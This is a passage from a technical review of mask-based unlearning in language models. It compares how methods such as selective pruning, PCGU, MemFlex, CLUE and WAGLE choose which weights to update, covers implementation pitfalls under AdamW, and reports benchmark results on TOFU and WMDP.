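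score(n) = I(D_f, n) / (I(D_r, n) + ε)

Here I is a measure of neuron n's activity on a dataset, and ε is a small constant that avoids division by zero. Pochinkov and Schoots tried four measures: the share of inputs with a positive activation, the mean absolute activation, the root mean square and the standard deviation. Suppose that on four tokens one neuron has activations 4, 0, 0, 0 and another has 1, 1, 1, 1. The mean absolute activation is 1 for both. The root mean square is 2 for the first and 1 for the second, while the share of positive activations is 0.25 for the first and 1 for the second. The standard deviation is 1.73 for the first and 0 for the second, whose constant activation carries no information about the input. They mostly used the mean absolute activation, which performed most reliably.

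The selective pruning method deletes the 2 per cent of neurons with the highest ratios by setting their input and output weights and biases to zero. It then recomputes the ratios and deletes the next 2 per cent. Repeating these steps matters because other parts of a network sometimes take over the function of a deleted part. The method needs samples of forget and retain text but no labelled answers.

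Pochinkov and Schoots removed programming ability while trying to keep performance on general text. In the largest OPT model they tested, with 6.7 billion parameters, accuracy fell by about 80 per cent on code and 20 per cent on general text. When the loss on general text was 5 per cent, the loss on code was about 35 per cent. Programming is a broad skill with distinctive text. When the target is one of 200 fictitious authors, however, the forget and retain questions look so alike that most ratios of forget to retain importance should be close to 1.

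They also scored attention neurons, the individual entries of the vectors that attention heads pass on. In OPT-1.3B, the largest gap between the accuracy losses on code and on general text was 59.6 points for MLP neurons and 28.4 for attention neurons. In Pythia-1.4B, the gaps were nearly equal, at 46.2 and 46.6. Leaving attention out, as DEPN does, may therefore matter little in one model and a lot in another.

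An activation is also only part of a neuron's contribution. A large activation may multiply a short value vector, or push the output in a direction that doesn't affect the answer. Unlike activation ratios, gradients account for both possibilities.

### Comparing gradient directions

A row of a weight matrix, or a whole module, has many weights, so its gradient has a direction as well as a size. *Unlearning Bias in Language Models by Partitioning Gradients* (Yu, Jeoung and colleagues, 2023) presents partitioned contrastive gradient unlearning (PCGU), which uses only the direction. PCGU is meant to weaken stereotypes about gender and occupation in BERT and similar models. Its mask unit is a row or a column of a weight matrix, and the 110-million-parameter BERT has about 114,000 rows or 88,000 columns.

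PCGU starts from pairs of sentences that differ only in a pronoun, such as "he" or "she" in a sentence about a professor preparing a keynote. For each row of weights, it computes the gradient of each pronoun's probability, and then the cosine between the two gradients. If both gradients are (2, 1), the cosine is 1. A change to the row that makes one pronoun more likely also does so for the other, so the row probably has to do with grammar. If the gradients are (2, 1) and (−1, −2), the cosine is −0.8, and the row affects which pronoun is more likely. PCGU selects the k rows with the lowest cosines. This would not work for single weights, because the cosine between two nonzero numbers is always 1 or −1.

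The ranking does not depend on gradient size, so gradients a thousand times smaller would give the same cosine of −0.8. Yu and colleagues chose this because gradient size depends heavily on unrelated factors. A less obvious difficulty is that both gradients come from the same masked sentence. When "he" and "she" together have nearly all the probability, one can rise only if the other falls. At probabilities of 0.92 and 0.07, as in the paper's illustration, the two gradients with respect to the model's output scores have a cosine of about −0.99. Most rows should then also have cosines near −1, and the ranking would depend on small departures from that value.

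PCGU fine-tunes the selected rows to make the stereotypical pronoun less likely, and recomputes the ranking for every batch of 64 pairs. It needs a label for which sentence of each pair the stereotype favours, but no retain data. In the cased version of BERT, updating 3,000 rows brought the share of stereotypical choices from 0.569 to 0.534, where 0.5 is ideal, and lowered a language-modelling score from 0.873 to 0.837. Updating every weight brought the share to 0.513 but cut the language-modelling score to 0.596. Updating randomly chosen single weights gave results similar to updating all of them. Randomly chosen whole rows would be a better control, because PCGU selects whole rows.

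Dige, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Social Biases in Language Models through Unlearning*, adapted PCGU to OPT and LLaMA-2. These models read only from left to right, so the contrasting words had to come at the end, as answers to a question. "Man" was one token but "woman" was two, which made the gradients hard to compare. Dige and colleagues therefore labelled the answers A and B and contrasted the letters, so the selected weights may have as much to do with choosing between letters as with gender.

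Dige and colleagues saw no change in bias when they updated fewer than 20 per cent of the rows. Above 20 per cent, bias did not fall steadily as the share grew. Updating 25 per cent in LLaMA-2-7B lowered the bias score from 0.667 to 0.613 but raised perplexity from 8.79 to 10.80. One explanation they offer is that PCGU treats rows as independent when it selects some and freezes the rest.

MemFlex, from Tian, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *To Forget or Not?*, compares forget gradients with retain gradients and also requires the forget gradient to be large. The mask units are LoRA modules, through which Tian and colleagues had earlier trained the data into the model. MemFlex replaces the answer to a forget question with a random one, computes the gradient, and averages over five such replacements to get G_f. The same procedure on retain questions gives G_r. A module enters the mask if

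cos(G_f, G_r) < μ and mean |G_f| > σ

where the mean is over the module's parameters. (The published formula for this size averages the retain gradient, but the text makes clear that the forget gradient is meant.) Tian and colleagues set the thresholds separately for each model and dataset.

| Data | Model | μ | σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | 0.92 | 0.0006 |
| Copyright | Qwen-1.5-7B-Chat | 0.94 | 0.0007 |
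| Privacy | LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | 0.96 | 0.0004 |
| Privacy | Qwen-1.5-7B-Chat | 0.94 | 0.0002 |

Three example modules, each with two parameters, illustrate the thresholds in the third row. The first has forget gradient (0.0007, 0.0003) and retain gradient (0.0007, 0.0004). Their cosine is 0.99, so MemFlex freezes the module. The second has the same forget gradient but a retain gradient of (0.0003, 0.0007). The cosine is 0.72 and the forget gradient's mean size is 0.0005, so the module enters the mask. The third has forget gradient (0.0001, −0.0001) and retain gradient (0.0001, 0.0001). These are at right angles, but MemFlex still freezes the module because its forget gradient is too small.

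The condition on direction is weak, because it excludes only modules whose forget and retain gradients are almost parallel. A cosine of 0.96 corresponds to an angle of 16 degrees, and 0.92 to 23 degrees. Unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions have a cosine near zero, so unless the two gradients nearly coincide in many modules, the condition excludes almost nothing and selection depends on size alone. They might well coincide, since both come from training the model on random answers.

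MemFlex fine-tunes the selected modules with gradient difference. The retain questions are close to the target. For example, a fictitious author's home address is in the forget set, while the same author's awards are in the retain set. Tian and colleagues report better retention than with full updates, although MemFlex's learning rate was six times that of the other methods.

The search excludes the original weights. This matters little for the fictitious authors, because the model learned about them only through LoRA. The copyrighted books, however, were already in its pretraining data, and Tian and colleagues attribute the higher perplexity in the book experiments to unlearning through the LoRA modules alone.

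### Separate circuits for forgetting and retaining

In *CLUE*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) object that a single ranking does not separate units that matter only for the forget set from units that matter for both the forget and retain sets. CLUE looks for two circuits. A circuit is a subset of the network's connections that nearly reproduces the full model's output on a given dataset. Its nodes, which Chen and colleagues call neurons, can be MLPs or the query, key and value matrices of attention heads, among others.

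CLUE next uses two tests to work out how each node combines its inputs. The first corrupts activations in an intact model, and the second restores correct activations in a corrupted model. Connections that matter only in the first test form an AND gate, where losing any one input disables the node. Connections that matter only in the second form an OR gate, where any one input is enough. Connections that matter in both tests have additive effects.

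The gates turn each circuit into a logical formula. A node is 1 if unlearning should keep it and 0 if unlearning should change it. CLUE requires the forget circuit to output 0 and the retain circuit to output 1, and passes both formulas to a SAT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical conditions.

| Forget circuit | Retain circuit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A AND B | A OR B | Change either A or B and keep the other |
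| A OR B | B AND C | Change A, keep C; B is in conflict |

In the second case, disabling the forget circuit requires changing both A and B, but the retain circuit depends on both B and C, so no value of B satisfies both conditions. The solver then searches for values that leave the fewest nodes in conflict.

The method first fine-tunes the nodes with the value 0 for one epoch on the forget loss alone, since changing them should not hurt the retain task. It then fine-tunes the conflict nodes for five epochs on the forget and retain losses together.

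CLUE handles the duplication that DEPN misses, because at an OR gate it must change every input that could produce the answer by itself. At an AND gate, changing only A breaks the forget circuit but leaves B intact, including any information it holds about the target. The formulas also don't specify whether to change A or B, so the choice depends on the solver.

Additive connections don't correspond exactly to any logic gate. CLUE treats them as OR gates in the forget circuit and AND gates in the retain circuit, so it must change all their inputs in the forget circuit and keep all their inputs in the retain circuit. A node that feeds additive connections in both circuits is therefore likely to end up in conflict. Such connections are probably common, because an MLP's output is a sum over its neurons, and the conflict groups are large. With the cyber part of WMDP as the forget set, 32 to 44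 per cent of all nodes were in conflict, depending on the retain task, and only 4 to 16 per cent were used only for forgetting.

The two groups together made up about 48 per cent of the nodes for each of four retain tasks, so the choice of retain data affected the split between them but barely changed the total. The splits were almost the same for the biology part of WMDP. With pronoun resolution as the retain task, for example, 15.7 per cent of nodes were purely for forgetting in the cyber case and 15.6 per cent in the biology case. This suggests, but does not prove, that both forget circuits consist largely of nodes used to answer such questions in general, and much less of nodes specific to cyberattacks or pathogens.

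CLUE requires more preparation than the other rules: corrupted inputs, a circuit search on each dataset, and a retain set that uses a specific skill, such as pronoun resolution or judging sentiment. Chen and colleagues compute the circuits only once, so the mask stays the same even if the knowledge moves to other weights during training. With these masks, 55 to 58 per cent of the parameters change on average across the three forget sets. Larger circuits gave better forgetting when Chen and colleagues compared different sizes.

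## Turning scores into a masked update

After scoring every weight or neuron, researchers still have to decide how to combine scores into units, how many units to select, whether to rank units across all layers or within each layer, and how the training code keeps the remaining weights fixed. Papers often describe these choices in a line or two of an appendix, although a poor choice can hide the effect of the scoring rule.

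### From scores to selected units

A mask over neurons needs one score per neuron, so scores for individual weights have to be combined. To apply WAGLE to value vectors, Lee and colleagues average its scores over the weights in each vector. They average signed scores, whereas WAGLE ranks weights by absolute value. A vector with scores 5, −5, 4 and −4 therefore averages 0 and ranks below a vector whose scores are all 1. *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning* (Citalamangalam Kumaran, Parakkal Unni and colleagues, 2026), which studies image classifiers, takes absolute values first and averages only the h highest scores in each neuron. Scores of opposite sign then cannot cancel, and a few high-scoring weights are enough to select a neuron.

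The next choice is between one ranking for the whole model and a quota for each layer. Suppose layer A has units with scores 8, 6, 5 and 4, layer B has units with scores 3, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the mask can include four units.

| Ranking | Selected in A | Selected in B |
|---|---|---|
| One global ranking | 8, 6, 5, 4 | none |
| Global, after dividing each score by its layer's total | 8, 6, 5 | 3 |
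| Quota of two per layer | 8, 6 | 3, 0.5 |

Citalamangalam Kumaran and colleagues rank neurons across all layers and select from the top until the selected neurons hold 30 per cent of the parameters. For their activation rule, Lee and colleagues normalize the scores within each layer before ranking them across all layers. A global ranking makes sense if a score of 3 means the same thing in every layer. Gradient scores come close to this because they all estimate effects on the same loss. Activations need the normalization more because they can be larger in some layers for reasons unrelated to the forget set. A per-layer quota avoids comparing scores across layers but, like SIMU's per-layer threshold, also selects units in irrelevant layers.

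### How many weights to select

Published selection ratios run from well under 1 per cent to 95 per cent.

| Work | Mask unit | Selection ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues (WAGLE) | single weight | 80–95% |
| Chen and colleagues (CLUE) | circuit node | 55–58% |
| SalUn (image models) | single weight | 50% |
| Citalamangalam Kumaran and colleagues (image models) | neuron | 30% |
| Dige and colleagues (LLaMA-2-7B) | matrix row | 25% |
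| Boglioni and colleagues (oracle mask) | single weight | 15% |
| Lee and colleagues | value vector | 10%, also 5% |
| Yu and colleagues (BERT) | matrix row | about 3% |
| Qian and colleagues | value vector | about 0.3% (Llama 3 8B), 1% (Gemma 2 2B), 32% (OLMo 3 7B) |

The oracle mask in the table marks exactly the weights where Boglioni and colleagues had injected the facts to be forgotten. They injected these facts into three separate groups of weights, each containing 5 per cent of the maskable weights.

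These percentages have different denominators. Lee and colleagues count only value vectors as candidates, so their 10 per cent is about 188 million weights in LLaMA-3.1-8B, or 2 per cent of the model. Qian and colleagues fix the number of weights instead of a percentage. Their budget of about six million is a larger share of Gemma 2 2B than of Llama 3 8B because Gemma has fewer value-vector weights to choose from. Chen and colleagues compute the percentage of weights changed in each matrix and then average these percentages, which counts a small matrix as much as a large one.

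The ratio can also change when someone else runs a method. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, PCGU changed 85 to 87 per cent of the parameters and DEPN changed 74 to 79 per cent. In the original experiments on BERT, PCGU changed about 3 per cent of the rows and DEPN about 0.5 per cent of the neurons. Such a comparison therefore provides little evidence about the narrow interventions originally proposed.

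WAGLE worked best on TOFU with 80 to 95 per cent of the weights selected, and the best ratio depended on the unlearning objective. Jia and colleagues concluded that no single ratio suits every method and task. At these settings, WAGLE mostly protects the remaining 5 to 20 per cent of the weights. On TOFU, where its score is close to the product of the forget and retain gradients, these are weights with a small gradient on the forget set, the retain set or both. Freezing them can still matter because AdamW, the optimizer Jia and colleagues used, divides each weight's gradient by that gradient's recent size, so a weight with a consistently tiny gradient moves about as far as any other.

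An experiment that updates 90 per cent of the weights therefore tests which weights are worth protecting, while one that updates 10 per cent tests which weights are enough to produce forgetting. If a fact depends on ten particular weights, a random mask at 90 per cent frees nine of them on average, so good forgetting doesn't show that a scoring rule has found them. A random mask at 10 per cent frees only one on average. Any two masks at 90 per cent also share at least 80 per cent of all weights, which leaves little room for a good rule to beat chance. A rule may be good at finding the least relevant tenth of the weights and bad at finding the most relevant tenth, so success at one ratio does not guarantee success at the other. Lee and colleagues covered both cases by comparing scored and random masks at 5 and 10 per cent of value vectors and at 80 per cent of individual weights, the ratio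 WAGLE uses.

Jia and colleagues' preliminary test ran NPO on TOFU with masks chosen by a Wanda ranking, and forgetting fell sharply as the masks allowed fewer weights to change. Their later comparison suggests that this drop came from Wanda rather than from narrow masks in general. On an average of four forgetting measures, the original model scored 0.24, full-parameter NPO 0.96, NPO with a random mask 0.95, and NPO with a Wanda mask only 0.33. If the two masks had the same selection ratio, the number of weights updated cannot explain the gap between them.

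### Where WAGLE's selected weights lie

When WAGLE selected 80 per cent of the weights in LLaMA-2-7B-chat for TOFU, it took an above-average share of the MLPs and of the value and output matrices of attention, which carry content from one position to another. It took a smaller share of the query and key matrices, which determine how much each position attends to the others. The selected share was highest in the early and middle layers. Selection by weight magnitude gave a markedly different pattern. Jia and colleagues infer that the important weights are not confined to the MLPs, where facts are usually thought to be stored. But because only 20 per cent of the weights were frozen, the finding mainly describes that frozen part, in which query and key weights are over-represented.

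An ordinary random mask has about the same density in every matrix. If a scored mask beats it, the reason may be how many weights the scored mask selects in each matrix, or which ones. A random mask with the same number of ones in each matrix as the scored mask would separate these two explanations, and it is no harder to draw.

### Keeping the other weights fixed

For a mask over whole layers or modules, the training code can simply leave the frozen tensors out of the optimizer. Masks over single weights or value vectors cut through tensors, and the obvious solution, setting the gradients of frozen weights to zero, fails under AdamW. One AdamW step is

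θ_i ← θ_i − η(a_i + ωθ_i)

where η is the learning rate, a_i is the running average of the gradient divided by the square root of the running average of its square, and ω is the weight decay. A gradient that is always zero makes a_i zero but leaves the decay, so each step multiplies the frozen weight by 1 − ηω. With η = 0.00005, the highest rate in Jia and colleagues' search, a common decay of 0.01, and the 500 steps they allow on WMDP, every frozen weight shrinks by 0.025 per cent. That is little for one weight, but it affects all of them. The error is easy to recognize because the ratio of final to original value is the same for every frozen weight, slightly below 1.

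Zeroing gradients also doesn't immediately stop a weight that was moving before the mask froze it. The optimizer's running average of past gradients keeps moving the weight, and at the usual setting of 0.9 it drifts by about nine more steps' worth of movement, most of it early on, before soon stopping. This happens when someone reuses the optimizer state from earlier training or changes the mask during unlearning. To compare masks from a checkpoint in the middle of a run, Qian and colleagues restore the optimizer state, learning-rate schedule, position in the data and random-number state along with the weights, so that only the mask differs.

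A safe implementation masks the whole step, including weight decay, as in Qian and colleagues' update rule. Restoring the frozen entries to their original values has the same effect if it is done after every step, but not if it is done only at the end, because the selected weights will have adapted to the drifted values. Jia and colleagues' formula, m ⊙ θ + (1 − m) ⊙ θ_o, is also safe, since the model computes with θ_o wherever the mask is 0. The code must then save the combined weights, because θ alone still contains the decayed entries.

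When training uses several masks in turn, as in CLUE, θ_o in the second stage has to mean the weights at the end of the first stage, or the formula discards all of the first stage's updates. Chen and colleagues' printed formula for the second stage also uses the forget mask where their text calls for the conflict mask, so code written from the formula would train the wrong nodes.

AdamW can almost entirely cancel a soft mask applied to the gradient. If a mask value of 0.1 multiplies a weight's gradient at every step, both the average gradient and the root of the average square shrink to a tenth. Their ratio a_i stays the same, so the weight moves as far as it would have with no mask. A soft mask therefore has to multiply the step, not the gradient. A result almost identical to full-parameter unlearning is a sign that the mask was applied to the gradient.

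With LoRA, the mask has to act on the product of the two thin matrices. Mola, Pereira and colleagues (2026), in *SPARE*, who remove concepts from image generators, compute a layer's output as

h = Wx + ((BA) ⊙ M)x

Weight decay cannot change the original matrix W, because W is not in the optimizer. But when the developer merges the adapter into the model, standard merging code adds BA without the mask and changes weights that were frozen throughout training. Mola and colleagues tried masks over single weights and over whole blocks, but ran their main benchmark at "0% of sparsity". If sparsity has its usual meaning here, the selection ratio was 100 per cent, so the benchmark did not test masking.

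### Step sizes and rounding

A learning rate tuned for full-parameter unlearning may be too small for a narrow mask. In the three-weight example above, updating only θ₁ halves the effect of the first step on the forget score, so the masked update needs twice the step size to match the full one. At the start of training, AdamW moves each selected weight by about η, which lowers the forget loss by roughly η times the sum of |f_i| over those weights. For a random 10 per cent mask, this sum is about a tenth of the sum over all weights, so forgetting starts at about a tenth of the speed.

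A saliency mask starts faster than a random mask of the same size. If the gradients follow a normal distribution, the top 10 per cent by absolute value account for about 26 per cent of the sum of absolute values, so at the same learning rate the saliency mask starts about 2.6 times as fast. After a fixed number of steps, it may seem better at forgetting only because it has gone further. A mask may also seem precise only because the model has barely changed, which keeps retention high but leaves forgetting weak. Tuning the learning rate separately for every mask, including random ones, addresses both problems. Jia and colleagues searched between 0.000001 and 0.00005 for each task and method, and Lee and colleagues adjusted the rate until each model had forgotten almost everything in the forget set.

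Gradient clipping, which scales gradients down when their overall norm exceeds a limit, can slow a masked run too. If the code clips before it masks, the frozen weights count towards the norm. With a random mask that selects 1 per cent of the weights for updating, the remaining gradient can be up to ten times smaller than if the code had masked first. This matters for plain gradient descent and much less for AdamW.

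Rounding can freeze weights that the mask selects. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language model training, the values nearest to 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart. A step of 0.00005 is less than half that distance, so the weight is rounded back to its old value each time. The problem is worst for large weights because the gaps grow with size. Keeping a 32-bit copy of the weights during training solves it. If Jia and colleagues trained without such a copy, rounding may be part of the reason why Wanda and magnitude masks, which favour large weights, produced so little forgetting with GradDiff and NPO. It cannot be the whole reason, since a magnitude mask changed the model a great deal with preference optimization.

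### Checking the mask, and what it costs

A mask can be checked by saving the weights before unlearning and comparing them afterwards, tensor by tensor, wherever the mask is 0. None should differ. The comparison should be exact because a tolerance can hide small changes. At a learning rate of 0.00001 and a weight decay of 0.01, fifty steps shrink a weight by five parts in a million, which a tolerance of one in 100,000 would miss. The comparison should also use the training precision, since rounding to 16 bits can erase such differences, and cover embeddings, normalization weights and anything else outside the mask. In *SIMU*, for instance, it would reveal the attention matrices that remain trainable.

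The share of selected weights that changed is also worth reporting, because rounding or zero gradients can make it much smaller than the selection ratio. Two trial runs catch most other mistakes. A mask of all zeros should leave the model unchanged bit for bit, and a mask of all ones should reproduce full-parameter unlearning from the same random seed, apart from randomness in the hardware.

For a seven-billion-parameter model, a mask with one bit per weight takes 0.875 GB. Stored as one-byte true-or-false values, it takes 7 GB, and as 16-bit numbers it takes 14 GB, as much as the model itself. A mask over LLaMA-2-7B's value vectors takes only 44 kilobytes. Boglioni and colleagues needed six masks over individual weights at once to inject their facts, and found it infeasible to store them separately. They packed the masks into one 32-bit number per weight, which would take 28 GB even for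 a single mask but has room for 32 and works when the model is split across several processors.

WAGLE's scoring takes 4 minutes, and developers can do it in advance. Using a mask changed the length of the 30-minute unlearning runs by no more than a tenth of a minute, because the code still computes a gradient for every weight. Finding the selection ratio takes longer than scoring. Jia and colleagues tuned it for each task, and trying five ratios at 30 minutes a run takes two and a half hours.

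## Does a mask protect other knowledge better than a full update?

A model that has barely changed shows little damage to its other knowledge, whichever weights training could update. Testing whether a mask protects that knowledge therefore requires measuring forgetting too, and comparing methods at equal forgetting or equal damage.

### Choosing the point of comparison

As unlearning proceeds, the model forgets more of the forget set and usually loses more of its other knowledge. Comparing two finished runs uses only one point from each, so a different stopping point can reverse the result. The table gives an invented example with two methods. Forgetting ranges from 0 to 1, and retention starts at 1.

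| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Retention when forgetting is 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Retention when forgetting is 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Forgetting when retention has fallen to 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.125 |
| Average retention over all levels of forgetting | 0.775 | 0.80 |

Method A is better for a developer who can accept a loss of only 5 per cent, because at that loss the model has forgotten four times as much as it has with method B. If the developer needs complete forgetting, method B is better. Neither is better in general, and a paper that reports only one row can make either method look better.

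Lee and colleagues use two measures that correspond to the last two rows. The first, MU95, is forget quality when the model's utility has fallen to 95 per cent of its starting value. Both utility and forget quality are TOFU scores. Utility combines results on questions about retained authors, real authors and world facts. Forget quality is the p-value of a statistical test that compares the unlearned model's answers on the forget set with those of a model that was not trained on it. Lee and colleagues report the logarithm of this p-value, so a perfect score is 0. If the test finds no significant difference between the two models at the usual 5 per cent level, the score is no lower than about −3.

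The second measure, AUES, is the area under a curve of retention against forgetting. Retention is the average extraction strength on the retain set, and forgetting is 1 minus the average extraction strength on the forget set. Extraction strength is the share of an answer that the model can complete by itself. If the model must be given the first quarter of an answer before it gets the rest right, the extraction strength is 0.75.

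Lee and colleagues draw the curve by training the model until it has forgotten almost everything, then blending the original weights θ_o with the trained weights θ. The blend is (1 − α)θ_o + αθ, with α raised from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, so each method needs one training run and gives 21 models. These models lie on a straight line between the two sets of weights and need not match the checkpoints from training, but a developer could use any of them.

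### WAGLE on TOFU

The best-known evidence for masking comes from single checkpoints. Jia and colleagues unlearned 10 per cent of the TOFU authors from LLaMA-2-7B-chat with three objectives. Their forgetting score averages four measures, including wrong answers on the forget questions. The utility score averages accuracy and word overlap with the correct answer on questions about retained authors, real authors and world facts.

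| Weights updated | GradDiff: forgetting | GradDiff: utility | NPO: forgetting | NPO: utility | Refusals: forgetting | Refusals: utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.245 | 0.904 | 0.245 | 0.904 | 0.245 | 0.904 |
| All | 0.516 | 0.812 | 0.958 | 0.562 | 0.723 | 0.889 |
| Random mask | 0.495 | 0.809 | 0.955 | 0.423 | 0.719 | 0.877 |
| Magnitude mask | 0.249 | 0.902 | 0.267 | 0.896 | 0.588 | 0.473 |
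| Wanda mask | 0.275 | 0.882 | 0.329 | 0.863 | 0.663 | 0.706 |
| LoRA | 0.317 | 0.866 | 0.940 | 0.680 | 0.722 | 0.867 |
| WAGLE mask | 0.535 | 0.813 | 0.960 | 0.619 | 0.742 | 0.894 |

WAGLE beat the full update on both scores with all three objectives. The gain in utility was substantial only for NPO, where the full update did a lot of damage. The gain was 0.001 with gradient difference and 0.005 with refusals.

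Even the NPO gain is hard to interpret, because the model trained with a random mask forgot as much as the fully updated one but ended with a utility of only 0.423. There is no obvious reason why freezing random weights should lower utility so much. The gap between the random mask and the full update, 0.139, is more than twice WAGLE's advantage of 0.057, and Jia and colleagues don't report the spread between runs. They also chose the learning rate separately for each method. All three models had forgotten nearly everything they were meant to, and training past that point can lower utility without raising the forgetting score, so part of the difference may come from how far each run went past it.

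The forgetting score does not penalize overshooting. In one published example, the model answers a forget question about a fictitious author's books with a string of unreadable characters, both after the full NPO update and after NPO with WAGLE. This counts as excellent forgetting, although a model that had never heard of the author would reply in ordinary English.

LoRA kept more utility than WAGLE under NPO (0.680 against 0.619) but forgot slightly less. It did much better on real authors (accuracy 0.740 against 0.548) and world facts (0.812 against 0.697). WAGLE did better on the retained fictitious authors (accuracy 0.591 against 0.538, word overlap 0.476 against 0.327). Those authors are the knowledge closest to the target, so the case for WAGLE is stronger here than it looks from the averages. LoRA is still a strong baseline. In an experiment by Qian and colleagues with planted facts,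 it beat updating the model's own weights for 35 of 36 targets.

The magnitude mask seems to protect other knowledge best under gradient difference and NPO, but only because the model hardly unlearned anything. Its forgetting scores are 0.249 and 0.267, respectively, compared with 0.245 for the original model.

### WAGLE on hazardous knowledge, Harry Potter and toxicity

WAGLE's strongest result is on WMDP. Jia and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B-beta to unlearn hazardous knowledge about biology and cybersecurity, and measured forgetting as the share of wrong answers, averaged over the two subjects. Random guessing would score 0.75.

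| Weights updated | GradDiff: forgetting | GradDiff: MMLU | NPO: forgetting | NPO: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.461 | 0.582 | 0.461 | 0.582 |
| All | 0.656 | 0.446 | 0.687 | 0.375 |
| Magnitude mask | 0.503 | 0.548 | 0.602 | 0.495 |
| Wanda mask | 0.531 | 0.509 | 0.512 | 0.552 |
| LoRA | 0.678 | 0.435 | 0.536 | 0.525 |
| WAGLE mask | 0.687 | 0.553 | 0.703 | 0.503 |

With gradient difference, WAGLE scored 0.553 on MMLU, compared with 0.446 for the full update, and also forgot more. Overshooting is a less likely explanation here than on TOFU, because the full update had not yet reached the guessing level. The setup of the NPO comparison favoured the full update, since Jia and colleagues gave it a retain weight λ of 4, against 1 in every other run, but it still scored almost 13 points lower than WAGLE.

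They did not try a random mask on WMDP, so the gain could come from freezing some weights rather than from freezing the right ones. A good result on this test also doesn't require scoring the weights. Gradient difference with WAGLE lowered the model's biology accuracy to 32.2 per cent and its MMLU score by 2.9 points. RMU, which updates three hand-picked layers, lowered biology accuracy to 31.2 per cent and MMLU by about one point.

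On the other two tasks, WAGLE improved forgetting but not protection. Both tasks used refusals as the objective, and neither compared WAGLE with a random mask. For the Harry Potter task, Jia and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on the books, unlearned 200 passages, and asked the model to continue text from the series. Word overlap with the real continuation fell from 0.165 to 0.074 with the full update and to 0.043 with WAGLE. With a request wording not used during unlearning, the overlaps were 0.074 and 0.048. Average accuracy on general tests was 60.9 per cent for the full update and 60.5 per cent for WAGLE.

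In the detoxification task, the average toxicity score on one set of prompts fell from 0.103 to 0.092 with the full update and to 0.067 with WAGLE. General accuracy was 62.3 per cent with the full update and 61.3 per cent with WAGLE. This is one of the two tasks where the large value of γ makes WAGLE's score nearly independent of the retain set. A mask chosen only for its effect on the forget loss could well increase forgetting without better protecting other knowledge. The results fit this explanation, but four tasks with different models and objectives can't establish it.

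### CLUE and the cost of a narrow retain set

Chen and colleagues compared CLUE with three full-parameter objectives and four other methods that locate weights before updating them. One of these four is MEMIT, a model-editing method that finds facts by corrupting a model's activations and restoring some of them. Each experiment used one skill as the retain set: resolving pronouns (the Winogrande test), judging sentiment, recognizing whether one text implies another, or simple logic. The table shows results with the cyber part of WMDP as the forget set, averaged over the four skills.

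| Method | Parameters changed | Forgetting | Retained skill | Other abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | none | 0.445 | 0.679 | 0.624 |
| Gradient ascent | 100% | 0.656 | 0.149 | 0.334 |
| NPO | 100% | 0.667 | 0.273 | 0.342 |
| Refusals | 100% | 0.681 | 0.497 | 0.370 |
| MEMIT | 76% | 0.677 | 0.522 | 0.379 |
| PCGU | 87% | 0.677 | 0.552 | 0.374 |
| DEPN | 79% | 0.706 | 0.609 | 0.406 |
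| WAGLE | 90% | 0.704 | 0.641 | 0.407 |
| CLUE | 58% | 0.725 | 0.798 | 0.429 |

CLUE changed the smallest share of the parameters and had the best average in every column. The biology and toxicity experiments had similar results, with a few exceptions on forgetting. But every method protected abilities outside the retain set poorly, as the last column shows. CLUE lost 0.195 of the original 0.624, and refusal training that updated every weight lost 0.254.

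WAGLE's results show that this collapse can be avoided. Its MMLU score was between 0.27 and 0.38 in these experiments but between 0.50 and 0.55 in those of Jia and colleagues, with the same model and hazards. Jia and colleagues used general text as the retain set. They also did not use refusals on WMDP, because the forget set is plain text rather than questions, and teaching a model to refuse plain text makes it forget unrelated knowledge. Chen and colleagues did use refusals. The retain set and the objective therefore seem to have affected general ability more than the choice of mask did.

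Scores for the retained skill also need careful interpretation. With Winogrande, a pronoun resolution task, as the retain set, CLUE's accuracy on it rose from 0.729 to 0.992. The model had trained on the task during unlearning, so this score reflects both what the mask protected and what the model newly learned. The same model scored only 0.610 on Winogrande in a standard set of general tests, probably because that set presents the questions differently.

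CLUE also differs from its rivals in its two-stage training schedule. Chen and colleagues tested some of these effects separately, using cyber hazards as the knowledge to forget and sentiment as the skill to retain. When they let every weight change in the second stage, accuracy on the retained skill fell from 0.910 to 0.646, while forgetting was almost the same. This is good evidence that limiting which weights could change in that stage protected the skill. Reversing the two stages also cut accuracy, to 0.718, so much of CLUE's advantage depends on the schedule. No experiment used random masks of the same sizes.

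Updating fewer parameters did not reliably protect more of the model's other knowledge. When Chen and colleagues varied the share of parameters updated from 10 to 90 per cent, forgetting increased with the share, but utility rose and fell. With MMLU questions as the retain set, CLUE produced more forgetting than WAGLE and about the same retention.

### Scored masks against random masks

Lee and colleagues ran the missing control. Their TOFU experiment used NPO as the objective, and each mask covered 10 per cent of the value vectors. The simplest of their three scoring rules, Activations, multiplies a neuron's activation by the length of its value vector. Results for random masks are averages over three masks, with the standard deviation after the ± sign.

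| Mask | Llama: AUES | Llama: MU95 | OLMo: AUES | OLMo: MU95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.529 ± 0.005 | −14.87 ± 0.33 | 0.582 ± 0.001 | −14.13 ± 0.22 |
| Activations | 0.522 | −16.84 | 0.542 | −14.44 |
| MemFlex | 0.491 | −15.97 | 0.508 | −16.53 |
| WAGLE | 0.525 | −16.61 | 0.517 | −15.17 |

Random selection had the best AUES and MU95 on both Llama and OLMo, so none of the three rules showed an advantage over it. Two of its leads are too small to mean much, because WAGLE's AUES on Llama is within one standard deviation of the random average and the MU95 of Activations on OLMo is only slightly further away. The MU95 leads on Llama and the AUES leads on OLMo are many times the standard deviation.

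Judging by the learning rates, one possible reason is that high-scoring weights affect the retained answers as much as the forget answers. To reach almost complete forgetting on Llama, the random masks needed a rate of 0.00006, while Activations and WAGLE needed only 0.00001, so the scored weights evidently had more influence on the forget answers. If they also had that much more influence on the retained answers, the model would forget faster but lose as much other knowledge.

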